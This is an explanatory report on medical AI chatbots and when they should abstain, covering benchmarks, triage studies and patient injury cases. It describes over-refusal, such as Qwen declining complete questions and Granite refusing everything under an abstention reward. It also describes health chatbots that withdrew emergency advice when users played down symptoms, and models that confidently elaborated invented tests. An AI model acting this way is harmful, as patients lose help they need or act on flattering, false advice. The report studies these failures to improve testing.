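| Complete | A full case with one correct diagnosis | Answer |
| Key fact removed | The same case without the result that settles it | Ask for the result, or keep the diagnosis open |
| False detail planted | The same case with a blood test that doesn't exist | Say that the test is unfamiliar |
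| No known answer | Whether this patient's cancer will come back | Give the known odds and say that nobody can be sure |
| Answerable control | The same case without an unimportant detail, or with a real but rare test | Answer |

The answerable questions are included to detect needless refusals, so they should resemble the unanswerable ones. If every unusual medical test name in the set is fake, a chatbot can score perfectly by rejecting every unusual name. Clinicians should also check each altered case, because a question may still be answerable after a fact is removed.

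The test measures how often the chatbot abstains when it should and how often it abstains on complete questions and controls. A chatbot that refuses everything scores 100% on both. With 100 questions of each kind, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between products may be due to chance. Testers should also ask each question several times, since the same chatbot may answer once and decline the next time.

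A chatbot's answers are easiest to grade when the question names something that doesn't exist, because any detailed explanation of it must be unsupported. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), 45 of 100 orthodontic questions were of this kind. Allaf and Ozcan also sorted errors by severity, because a made-up treatment protocol can do more harm than a made-up citation.

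#### Good and bad answers to an incomplete question

Suppose a parent asks, "How much liquid paracetamol can I give my daughter for a fever?" The answer depends on her age, her weight and the strength of the medicine.

| Reply | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Give her 10 ml every six hours. I'm not a doctor, so please check with your pediatrician." | Bad: a dose that suits a ten-year-old could be several times too large for a baby, and the disclaimer doesn't change the dose |
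| "I can't give advice about medicines. Please see a doctor." | Bad: the parent could read the missing facts off the bottle and a scale |
| "I can't give a dose yet. How old is she, what does she weigh, and what strength is on the label? If she is under three months old, very drowsy or struggling to breathe, get urgent medical help now." | Good: it withholds the dose, asks for facts the parent can find and puts no delay in the way of urgent care |

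The test should then have the parent supply the three facts, after which the chatbot should give a dose. If it doesn't, it has the problem that Yang and Wu observed in Qwen, which asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence.

### Removing a key fact

Machcha and colleagues' MedAbstain benchmark uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. To remove the key fact, GPT-4.1-mini listed the facts in each question, picked the one whose absence would most obscure the correct answer, and rewrote the question without it.

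The table shows results on AMBOSS for models that reasoned step by step and saw no worked examples. The accuracy columns are for the versions without an option to abstain.

| Model | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstained, complete | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 44% | 2% | 8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 43% | 36% | 0% | 1% |
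| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 37% | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 35% | 56% | 66% |

GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model, and it never abstained, even when it had the option. It answered every incomplete question and got 35% of them wrong. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, was hardly more cautious.

Qwen2.5 7B failed in the opposite way, abstaining on 56% of the complete questions as well as 66% of the incomplete ones. The missing fact made little difference to whether it abstained. If the test had included only incomplete questions, it would have looked like the safest model in the table. Having the option to abstain also cut its correct answers to complete questions from 46% to 25%.

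The researchers told the models that one option was correct and asked them to select it, without suggesting that a wrong answer was worse than abstaining. This may explain part of GPT-4.1's result, but the model also never abstained when the researchers added worked examples, including some in which abstaining was the right answer. The OpenAI figures need checking. All four OpenAI models have an abstention rate of exactly zero in every AMBOSS condition, and in one table GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is identical to four decimal places for complete and incomplete questions, which looks like a copying error.

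Machcha and colleagues concluded that offering an option to abstain raises a model's uncertainty much more than removing a fact does. They measured uncertainty by the size of the model's conformal prediction set, the list of answers it can't rule out. But the abstention option can join that list. For GPT-4.1-nano, the average list often grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase of exactly one. Some of the reported rise in uncertainty therefore comes from the list having one more possible answer.

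The researchers also asked people to review a sample of 49 altered questions given to Qwen models. The reviewers judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them. The models abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%), and on 2 of the other 11. Seven abstentions are too few to show how often abstaining was justified, but failing to abstain on 33 of 38 questions is a clear failure. Clinicians should also check the altered questions, since the reviewers judged more than a fifth of them still answerable.

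### Planting a false detail

A chatbot may also need to doubt what the user has told it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, which physicians checked, for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. Each case included one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

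Omar and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Across six models and three settings, the failure rate ranged from 50% to 82%. A prompt that warned the models about false information lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, did not significantly reduce failures. This makes sense if the models fail because they treat the invented detail as real, since less randomness would only make them do so more consistently.

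The warning is easy to add, but every case in the experiment contained a false detail, so the results don't show whether the warning also made the models doubt real but rare tests. A hospital that wants to add such a warning should first try it on answerable cases without false details.

These models are now old, and newer ones are not necessarily better at this. Respan, a software vendor, reports that a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* repeated the test with GPT-5, which failed 65% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Models with more medical knowledge may also be better at inventing plausible accounts of tests that don't exist.

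A larger study from the same group tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the prompts came from social media discussions, simulated cases, and real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, said the way a claim was written affected the models' responses more than whether it was correct. This is a particular danger for tools that summarize records, because a mistake in a discharge note looks like the rest of the note. Testers should therefore put the same false detail in a patient's casual message and in a formal note and compare the results.

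### Keeping several diagnoses open

Early in a consultation, a doctor makes a list, called the differential diagnosis, of diseases that could explain the symptoms, then orders tests to narrow it. Keeping several diseases on the list is a way to admit uncertainty without refusing to help.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The researchers ran every case three times. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded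 80%.

The second figure sounds worse than it is because the scoring was all or nothing. Each question asked the model to select every option that applied, and a single omission or wrong inclusion counted as a failure. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all eight right only 17% of the time, a failure rate of 83%. The researchers' analysis of accuracy on individual questions is a fairer measure of the gap, and it still shows a large difference, with differential diagnosis about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis.

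Rao and colleagues interpret the results to mean that models settle on one answer too early. The failure rate alone can't prove this, since a model that listed too many diseases would also fail. Counting omitted and wrongly included diagnoses separately would distinguish the two problems. Omissions matter more for safety, because a doctor rarely tests for a disease that isn't on the list.

The researchers tested the models with optional reasoning settings off and web search disabled, so the same models might do better in everyday use. The cases are public, and some models may have been trained on them, which would have raised their scores. The researchers did not compare the models with doctors, who might also fail many questions under all-or-nothing scoring. The newest models tested were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 and Grok 4, so the scores are now out of date.

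### HealthBench and its successors

MedAbstain offers a fixed list of answers, which real conversations don't have. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades free-text replies. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should or shouldn't contain.

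Two of HealthBench's seven themes concern abstention. *Medmarks* (2026) describes the first, "context-seeking", as noticing that key information is missing and asking for the most useful piece of it. It describes the second, "responding under uncertainty", as hedging appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is unsettled. A smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 examples with 34 criteria that several physicians agreed on. These criteria cover critical behavior such as emergency referrals.

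GPT-4.1 grades the replies. The Decoder reports that its grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched each other's. Rao and colleagues, however, argue that using language models to generate test cases and rubrics raises doubts about how realistic and valid the results are. Agreement among doctors may also be a weak standard for grading how replies handle uncertainty, because doctors can reasonably disagree about how much hedging a reply needs.

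Leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance was a third lower and that models were still unreliable at seeking context and handling emergencies. Buyers should also ask for the worst-case score, because the single reply a patient sees may be worse than average.

OpenAI followed in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinicians' tasks. In about a third of its examples, physicians were trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for health professionals, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. LLM Stats' *HealthBench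 Professional* lists a score of 66.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

These models are much better at medical conversation than those of 2025, but the overall scores don't show how often they admit ignorance. A rubric can also give points for accuracy, completeness and clear writing, so a model's overall score could rise even if it became worse at asking for missing facts. A buyer who cares about abstention should request the scores for the two relevant themes, and ask how often the model requests more information when it already has enough.

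### What the remedies cost

#### Offering a way out

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Jha and colleagues gave two small models multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, added an "I don't know" option, and told the models to answer only if certain. One of them, Qwen-3-4B, then abstained on 7.3% of the questions. The share it answered wrongly fell from 32.5% to 27.3%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 67.5% to 65.4%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 5 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones. That is a good result for a change that needs no training, but most of the errors remained.

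#### Rewarding abstention in training

Jha and colleagues then trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". If *p* is the model's chance of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. It therefore pays to answer only if

*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2.

This is Chow's rule with the penalties expressed as rewards. The table shows the threshold for each reward the researchers tried and what the trained models did.

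| Reward *r* | Answering pays above | Granite (2B): correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen (4B): correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. Even a random guess on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right, so under the formula, abstaining never scores higher on average than guessing.

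When refusing a question earned a reward of 0.3, Granite refused every question. It had been right 46.8% of the time before training, so answering everything would have earned an average of −0.06. Refusing everything was therefore the better policy for a model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen was right more often and could evidently distinguish them to some extent, so it kept answering the questions where its confidence was higher.

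The share of Qwen's answers that were wrong (its selective error) fell from 32.5% to about 18%. Per 100 questions, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers than the original model but also 19.5 fewer correct ones, and it left 41 unanswered. On Kompa and colleagues' scale, the change is worthwhile only if an unanswered question does less than about 54% as much harm as a wrong answer. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

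The method failed at first on open-ended mathematics problems, which require free-text answers. Granite almost never gave the answer "I don't know" before training, so the reward had nothing to reinforce and the model still never abstained afterwards. The researchers solved this by first teaching it to abstain on 30% of the training questions, chosen at random. After further training, it abstained on 39% of the test problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct ones from 46% to 35%. A medical chatbot that answers in free text could have the same difficulty, though results on mathematics may not carry over exactly.

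#### Looking up evidence and asking questions

Retrieval means giving the model documents to consult before it replies. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with follow-up questions. It uses more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines, turned into a network of about 22,000 medical terms and 100,000 links, such as those between a drug and its side effects.

The system starts with only a patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn it looks up links related to what the patient has said, ranks them by relevance, and decides whether to give a diagnosis or ask another question. In one example, a patient has abdominal pain, and the network links a type of HIV drug to inflammation of the pancreas, so the system can consider a cause that the patient's first message did not suggest.

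Dang and colleagues tested the system on 3,061 cases from three sets of medical questions. Every method used GPT-4, and a second program played the patient. Each cell shows the accuracy of the final answer and the average number of turns.

| How the model decides whether to answer | AfriMed-QA | MedQA | CRAFT-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates its confidence from 1 to 5 | 58%, 2.6 turns | 64%, 4.6 turns | 62%, 5.0 turns |
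| Makes a yes-or-no decision | 65%, 13.8 turns | 73%, 13.0 turns | 70%, 12.2 turns |
| Reads long documents first | 57%, 1.2 turns | 59%, 3.3 turns | 59%, 3.3 turns |
| KnowGuard | 73%, 5.3 turns | 74%, 5.4 turns | 72%, 6.5 turns |

KnowGuard was the most accurate in all three sets, but its lead over the yes-or-no method was only 1 to 2 percentage points in two of them. Its main advantage is that it asked less than half as many questions as that method, which matters because a worried patient may answer five questions but give up before the thirteenth.

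Giving the model long documents made it answer early and get more than 40% of the cases wrong. The missing fact was about the patient, so medical documents about diseases couldn't supply it. A developer who adds retrieval to a chatbot should check that it still asks questions.

The simulated patient had the full record and answered truthfully, whereas real patients forget things and few can supply a blood result on request. Dang and colleagues also defined abstaining as asking another question, so the system could not hand a case to a person. More than a quarter of its final answers were wrong. The researchers describe it as a research prototype that is not for clinical use.

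Retrieval also takes time. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites an earlier system in which mandatory web searches cut the rate of false content from roughly 10% to 3% but made replies take three to five times as long. This delay is acceptable for a question about a chronic rash, but less so when a patient is getting worse.

#### Handing over to a clinician

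When the missing fact needs an examination or a test, more questions won't help and someone has to take over. The main burden is staff time. If a clinic's chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day and a nurse spends five minutes on each one it passes on, Qwen's original abstention rate of 7.3% would create about six hours of nursing work a day. Its rate of 41% after training would create 34 hours, which is more than four nurses working full shifts.

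When a chatbot stops and refers a patient, it can reduce the work for whoever takes over by passing on what the patient has said, which fact is still missing and why it stopped. Testers should include this handover in the test, because if they score only the chatbot's words, a referral to a closed service will look like a success.

### Tools for clinicians and tools for the public

How a chatbot should respond to missing information depends on who is asking. If a potassium result is missing, a chatbot for doctors can name the test and leave the doctor to order it. A member of the public can't order the test and may not know what potassium has to do with their medicine. A public chatbot should ask only for information people can find out at home, and it should mention signs of an emergency before it asks for anything. The two kinds of chatbot therefore need different test questions and rubrics.

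OpenAI's stated aims for ChatGPT are close to what these tests measure. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a good reply as one that notices missing information, is open about doubt without sounding too sure, and makes clear when a person needs medical attention. These goals don't commit OpenAI to a particular rate of abstention, and only testing can show how far a given version meets them.

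Rao and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are not ready for patients to use unsupervised, and recommend limiting them to low-uncertainty tasks supervised by a clinician. But supervision also has limits. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a developer of the BODHI framework, points out that disagreeing with a fluent recommendation takes considerable mental effort, especially on a busy shift. He wants the system to show its uncertainty so that clinicians don't have to second-guess every answer.

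A model's performance depends partly on the product built around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional on its own, 11 points lower than in ChatGPT for Clinicians. A good result for the clinicians' version is therefore weak evidence of how well the public version performs, and a hospital should test the product that its staff or patients will use, with the same instructions, search tools and access to records.

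Public chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced the replacement of GPT-5.5 Instant on August 6. A hospital can ask the vendor of a clinical tool to keep one version fixed for the length of a contract, but it has no such control over a chatbot that patients use at home. A hospital that recommends such a chatbot should rerun its test after every model change and keep some questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

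## Harm from confident wrong answers

When a chatbot explains a blood test that doesn't exist, it makes a confident error, but in a benchmark nobody acts on it. Evidence that such errors hurt people comes in three grades:

- *Patient injury*: a specific person came to harm after someone followed a tool's output.
- *Live error*: a tool gave a wrong output about a real patient, whether or not harm followed.
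- *Simulated failure*: a tool gave a wrong output about an invented case.

Abstaining could have prevented an error only if the tool could detect something, such as a low confidence score or a missing fact, that distinguished that case from the ones it got right.

### Patients who followed a chatbot's advice

The most serious published patient injury is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He became paranoid and began to hallucinate, but recovered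 after three weeks in hospital, partly under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

The doctors had no access to the patient's chat log and could only infer that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. The reply also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

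A confidence score might not have helped, because bromide can replace chloride for purposes other than diet, such as cleaning. The man's purpose was missing, and one follow-up question would have revealed it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. But someone experimenting with his diet may not think he needs a professional.

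*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes another patient injury, which involved a delay of about 24 hours. A man in his 60s had episodes of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. His specialist called them harmless but told him to see a doctor or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT 3.5, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" It replied that this was possible and usually temporary, and that he should inform his physician. He stayed at home until a third episode, then called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

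The title blames ChatGPT, but the specialist had also reassured the man, who admitted hoping for an explanation that would save him a trip to hospital. ChatGPT's reply was a fair answer to the general question he had typed. When the doctors asked whether the symptoms could be a stroke, it told them not to delay seeking care. Since the model could produce the right warning, a question about what he was experiencing at that moment would have helped.

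In July 2026, CBS News reported on a Florida man's lawsuit, which claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A tool *under-triages* if it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs, and *over-triages* if it recommends more urgent care than the patient needs. The best-known test of a consumer product is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). This study belongs to the lowest grade, simulated failure.

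OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and the researchers tested it from January 9 to 11, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied each one in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance, which gave 960 responses. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department, and it never refused.

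Physicians had agreed on a single correct triage level for half of the vignettes. Among these, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%) and over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 (65%). It sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency department, but it told most of them to book an appointment they didn't need.

The 52% comes from only four vignettes, which describe an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

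In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. A rule that escalates every case in which the tool identifies such a sign would have caught this error without any measure of confidence, though it would also send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

Irrelevant information could also change the advice. In borderline cases, the recommended level changed in 13.3% of responses when the message included a comment from friends or family, compared with 3.3% without one. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner referring him to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results.

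#### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original study's prompt had forbidden clarifying questions and required one of four letters as the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the format and gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

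| Format | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer as a letter | 21% |

Allowing free text therefore made the measured result worse, contrary to what one would expect from OpenAI's objection. But every free-text answer counted as under-triage was only one level too low, and the typical advice was to be seen the same day and go to the emergency department if symptoms worsened or a home test was abnormal. The scale had no level for this advice, so the graders recorded it as 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers judged most of them safe and disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma case.

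Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice conditional on a fact the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Both are forms of partial abstention, and a test that ends after one message can't show whether they work. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with scripted patient replies, so that a model can ask questions before its advice is scored.

#### Other products and later versions

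Tests of other chatbots also found both kinds of error, in very different proportions. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about lung disease, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers older patients. All of the failures were simulated.

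| Cases and product | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine, ChatGPT Health | 33/64 emergencies (52%) | 83/128 non-urgent cases (65%) |
| Psychiatry, 15 chatbots | 23/415 emergencies (5.5%) | 763/1,259 other cases (61%) |
| Lung disease, ChatGPT-5.5 | 4/50 high-risk cases (8%) | 8/150 (5%) |
| Lung disease, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8/50 high-risk cases (16%) | 10/150 (7%) |
| Lung disease, Grok 4.1 | 11/50 high-risk cases (22%) | 11/150 (7%) |
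| Late-life depression, ChatGPT | 9/90 (10%) | 7/90 (8%) |
| Late-life depression, Gemini | 14/90 (16%) | 8/90 (9%) |
| Late-life depression, Doubao | 20/90 (22%) | 10/90 (11%) |

Readers can't use the rows to rank products across studies, because the cases and scales differ. In the lung disease and depression studies, only 1% to 6% of the chatbots' responses lacked an explicit recommendation, so abstention had almost no effect on the results.

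OpenAI has since changed its models, and in June 2026 it reported that physicians had found fewer missed warning signs in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in answers from older models or other physicians. The January figures therefore describe an earlier version of the product, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't include an under-triage rate that could be compared with them.

### Whether the chatbots showed any doubt

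Weilnhammer and colleagues asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The rating was high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 that missed an emergency, so no threshold on that rating could have caught those errors.

If a model makes the same mistake every time, the consistency of its answers gives users no warning. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese vignettes, reducing the randomness of a model's output made its answers more reproducible, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases.

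A model that gives a probability for each level of urgency may offer a more useful signal. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 such models on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones. On the synthetic cases, the best models chose the right level 72.1% of the time, which is too low to rely on alone. But with a 5% error margin, the best model could decide whether a case was an emergency for about half of users, using only basic facts and answers about warning signs. A symptom checker could ask the other half more questions. This is selective prediction with about 50% coverage, although a 5% margin may be too generous if most of the errors are missed emergencies.

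### Triage tools with real patients

Errors in live use are harder to find than errors in simulations. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. In one study, a tool under-triaged 14 of 126 assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to a tool.

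Finding no serious events in a study of 581 patients is only partly reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200. Correct advice also doesn't guarantee that patients get care. In another study, 53% of the patients a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented errors by decision-support tools in live use come from a sepsis model supplied by Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers published a large test. Wong and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About one flag in eight was correct.

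A missed case here is one the model didn't flag. Doctors may still have recognized it, and the study doesn't show that the model harmed any patient. But the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a patient didn't have sepsis. About 5.4% of unflagged patients had it, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

Abstaining on borderline scores would have helped little. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time (chance is 50%). As a result, many patients with sepsis had low scores and looked safe. A warning about missing data might have caught some of them, as Shashikumar and colleagues suggest for their tool, COMPOSER.

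Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Local training may improve how the tool ranks patients by risk, but it doesn't by itself allow the tool to withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, reported in *NEJM AI* that the Epic model did no better than chance once they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognized the sepsis. Much of its apparent performance had come from signs that staff were already treating the patient. A hospital should check which version a published result covers, and test its own version on predictions made before treatment began.

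### Imaging devices that should have withheld a finding

Mammography software in clinical use in Britain kept giving findings after a routine upgrade altered the images, and its recall rate tripled. A check that compared new images with those from before the upgrade could have held back the results until someone recalibrated the threshold. The Royal College of Radiologists' account doesn't report an injury, but unnecessary recalls cause worry and use up appointments.

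Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analyzed 266 adverse event reports to the FDA about various machine-learning devices. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% of the events involved actual harm. Input problems are the easiest for a device to detect, so a no-result output might have prevented some of these events.

AI devices have also been recalled for wrong outputs. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls among 950 AI devices and attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall shows that a device had a fault but not that it injured anyone, and many recalls require only a software correction.

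Such records usually don't show whether abstention would have helped. The FDA's standard report form has no field for the model's confidence. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices for *npj Digital Medicine* and found that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to judge whether AI had played any part. Manufacturers could fix this by logging the confidence score, the software version and the result of any quality check with every output.

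### Finding confident errors in everyday use

A hospital that checks only the cases its tool declined to answer will never find a confident error. It also has to review a sample of the answered cases, grouped by the tool's confidence. For example, if a tool answers 10,000 cases in three months, clinicians might review 700 of them.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Reviewed | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong answers |
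|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 7,000 | 300 | 9 (3%) | 210 |
| 90% to 99% | 2,000 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 120 |
| 80% to 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 150 |

The top band, where the tool states a confidence of 99% or more, has the lowest error rate but the most errors, because most answers fall into it. The tool should be wrong at most 1% of the time in this band, but the error rate estimated from the sample is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Raising the threshold to 90% would remove about 150 errors along with 850 correct answers, but it would leave the 210 errors in the top band. To catch those, the hospital would need a better confidence score or a second check that works differently.

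The overall selective error is 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8%. Dividing the 51 errors found by the 700 cases reviewed would give 7.3%, which is too high because doubtful answers are overrepresented in the sample. Reviewers should reach their own conclusion before they see the tool's, or automation bias will make them miss some errors. For triage, the hospital can check whether patients the tool sent home came back as emergencies within a few days.

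#### What overrides and satisfaction scores leave out

An override shows that a clinician disagreed with the tool but not whether the clinician was right, as with the rejected alerts in the German breast screening study. A low override rate is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the tool is accurate or that staff have stopped checking it. Errors that nobody overrides are the most likely to reach a patient.

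Users can be satisfied with bad advice. The man with the transient ischemic attack later called ChatGPT's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users talked to health chatbots modeled on services in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots recognized emergencies but withdrew their advice when users played down their symptoms. This would have earned high ratings for satisfaction or helpfulness, because the users got the answer they wanted.

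Automated monitoring covers far more conversations than human reviewers can. OpenAI says the share of ChatGPT's health responses flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the number still flagged could be small or very large. If 1 response in 1,000 was flagged before, about 290,000 in every billion would still be flagged after the fall. A check for false statements might also have missed the problem with the reply to the man with double vision, because the danger lay in what the reply left out.

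### Why harm is undercounted

An injury can be counted only if someone connects it to an AI tool. The man with bromide poisoning at first told staff that he took no medicines or supplements, and they learned that he had used ChatGPT only after he had improved. A patient who dies at home after false reassurance from a tool can't tell staff about it later, and a doctor who treats a late case of appendicitis may never ask whether the patient had consulted one.

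Confident errors are especially easy to miss when counting a tool's mistakes. An abstention shows a message on the screen and often leads to a referral, while a wrong "normal" result looks the same as a correct one. If the patient gets worse, staff may attribute it to the disease. In hospitals, clinicians also correct some of the tool's mistakes without reporting them, so near misses go uncounted too.

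Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot may not legally be a device, in which case this duty doesn't apply. Journals are also more likely to publish a striking poisoning than an ordinary delay in care. Published cases therefore can't be used to calculate an injury rate, even though OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

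Researchers also can't estimate injuries by multiplying that number by an under-triage rate from vignettes, because few users have an emergency, some ignore the advice, and others would have waited just as long without it. For a better estimate, researchers would need to link consenting users' conversations to their later medical records and compare those users with people who sought advice in other ways. Such a study could also count the people who got help sooner because of a chatbot's advice.

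## Harm from declining too often

When a tool declines a case, the patient still needs an answer. The case may join a specialist's queue, the clinician may decide without help, or the patient may have to make a second appointment, which many never attend. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians missed more diagnoses after an abstention than they did without AI. The best evidence comes from retinal screening, where clinics in several countries have used AI on large numbers of patients.

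### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

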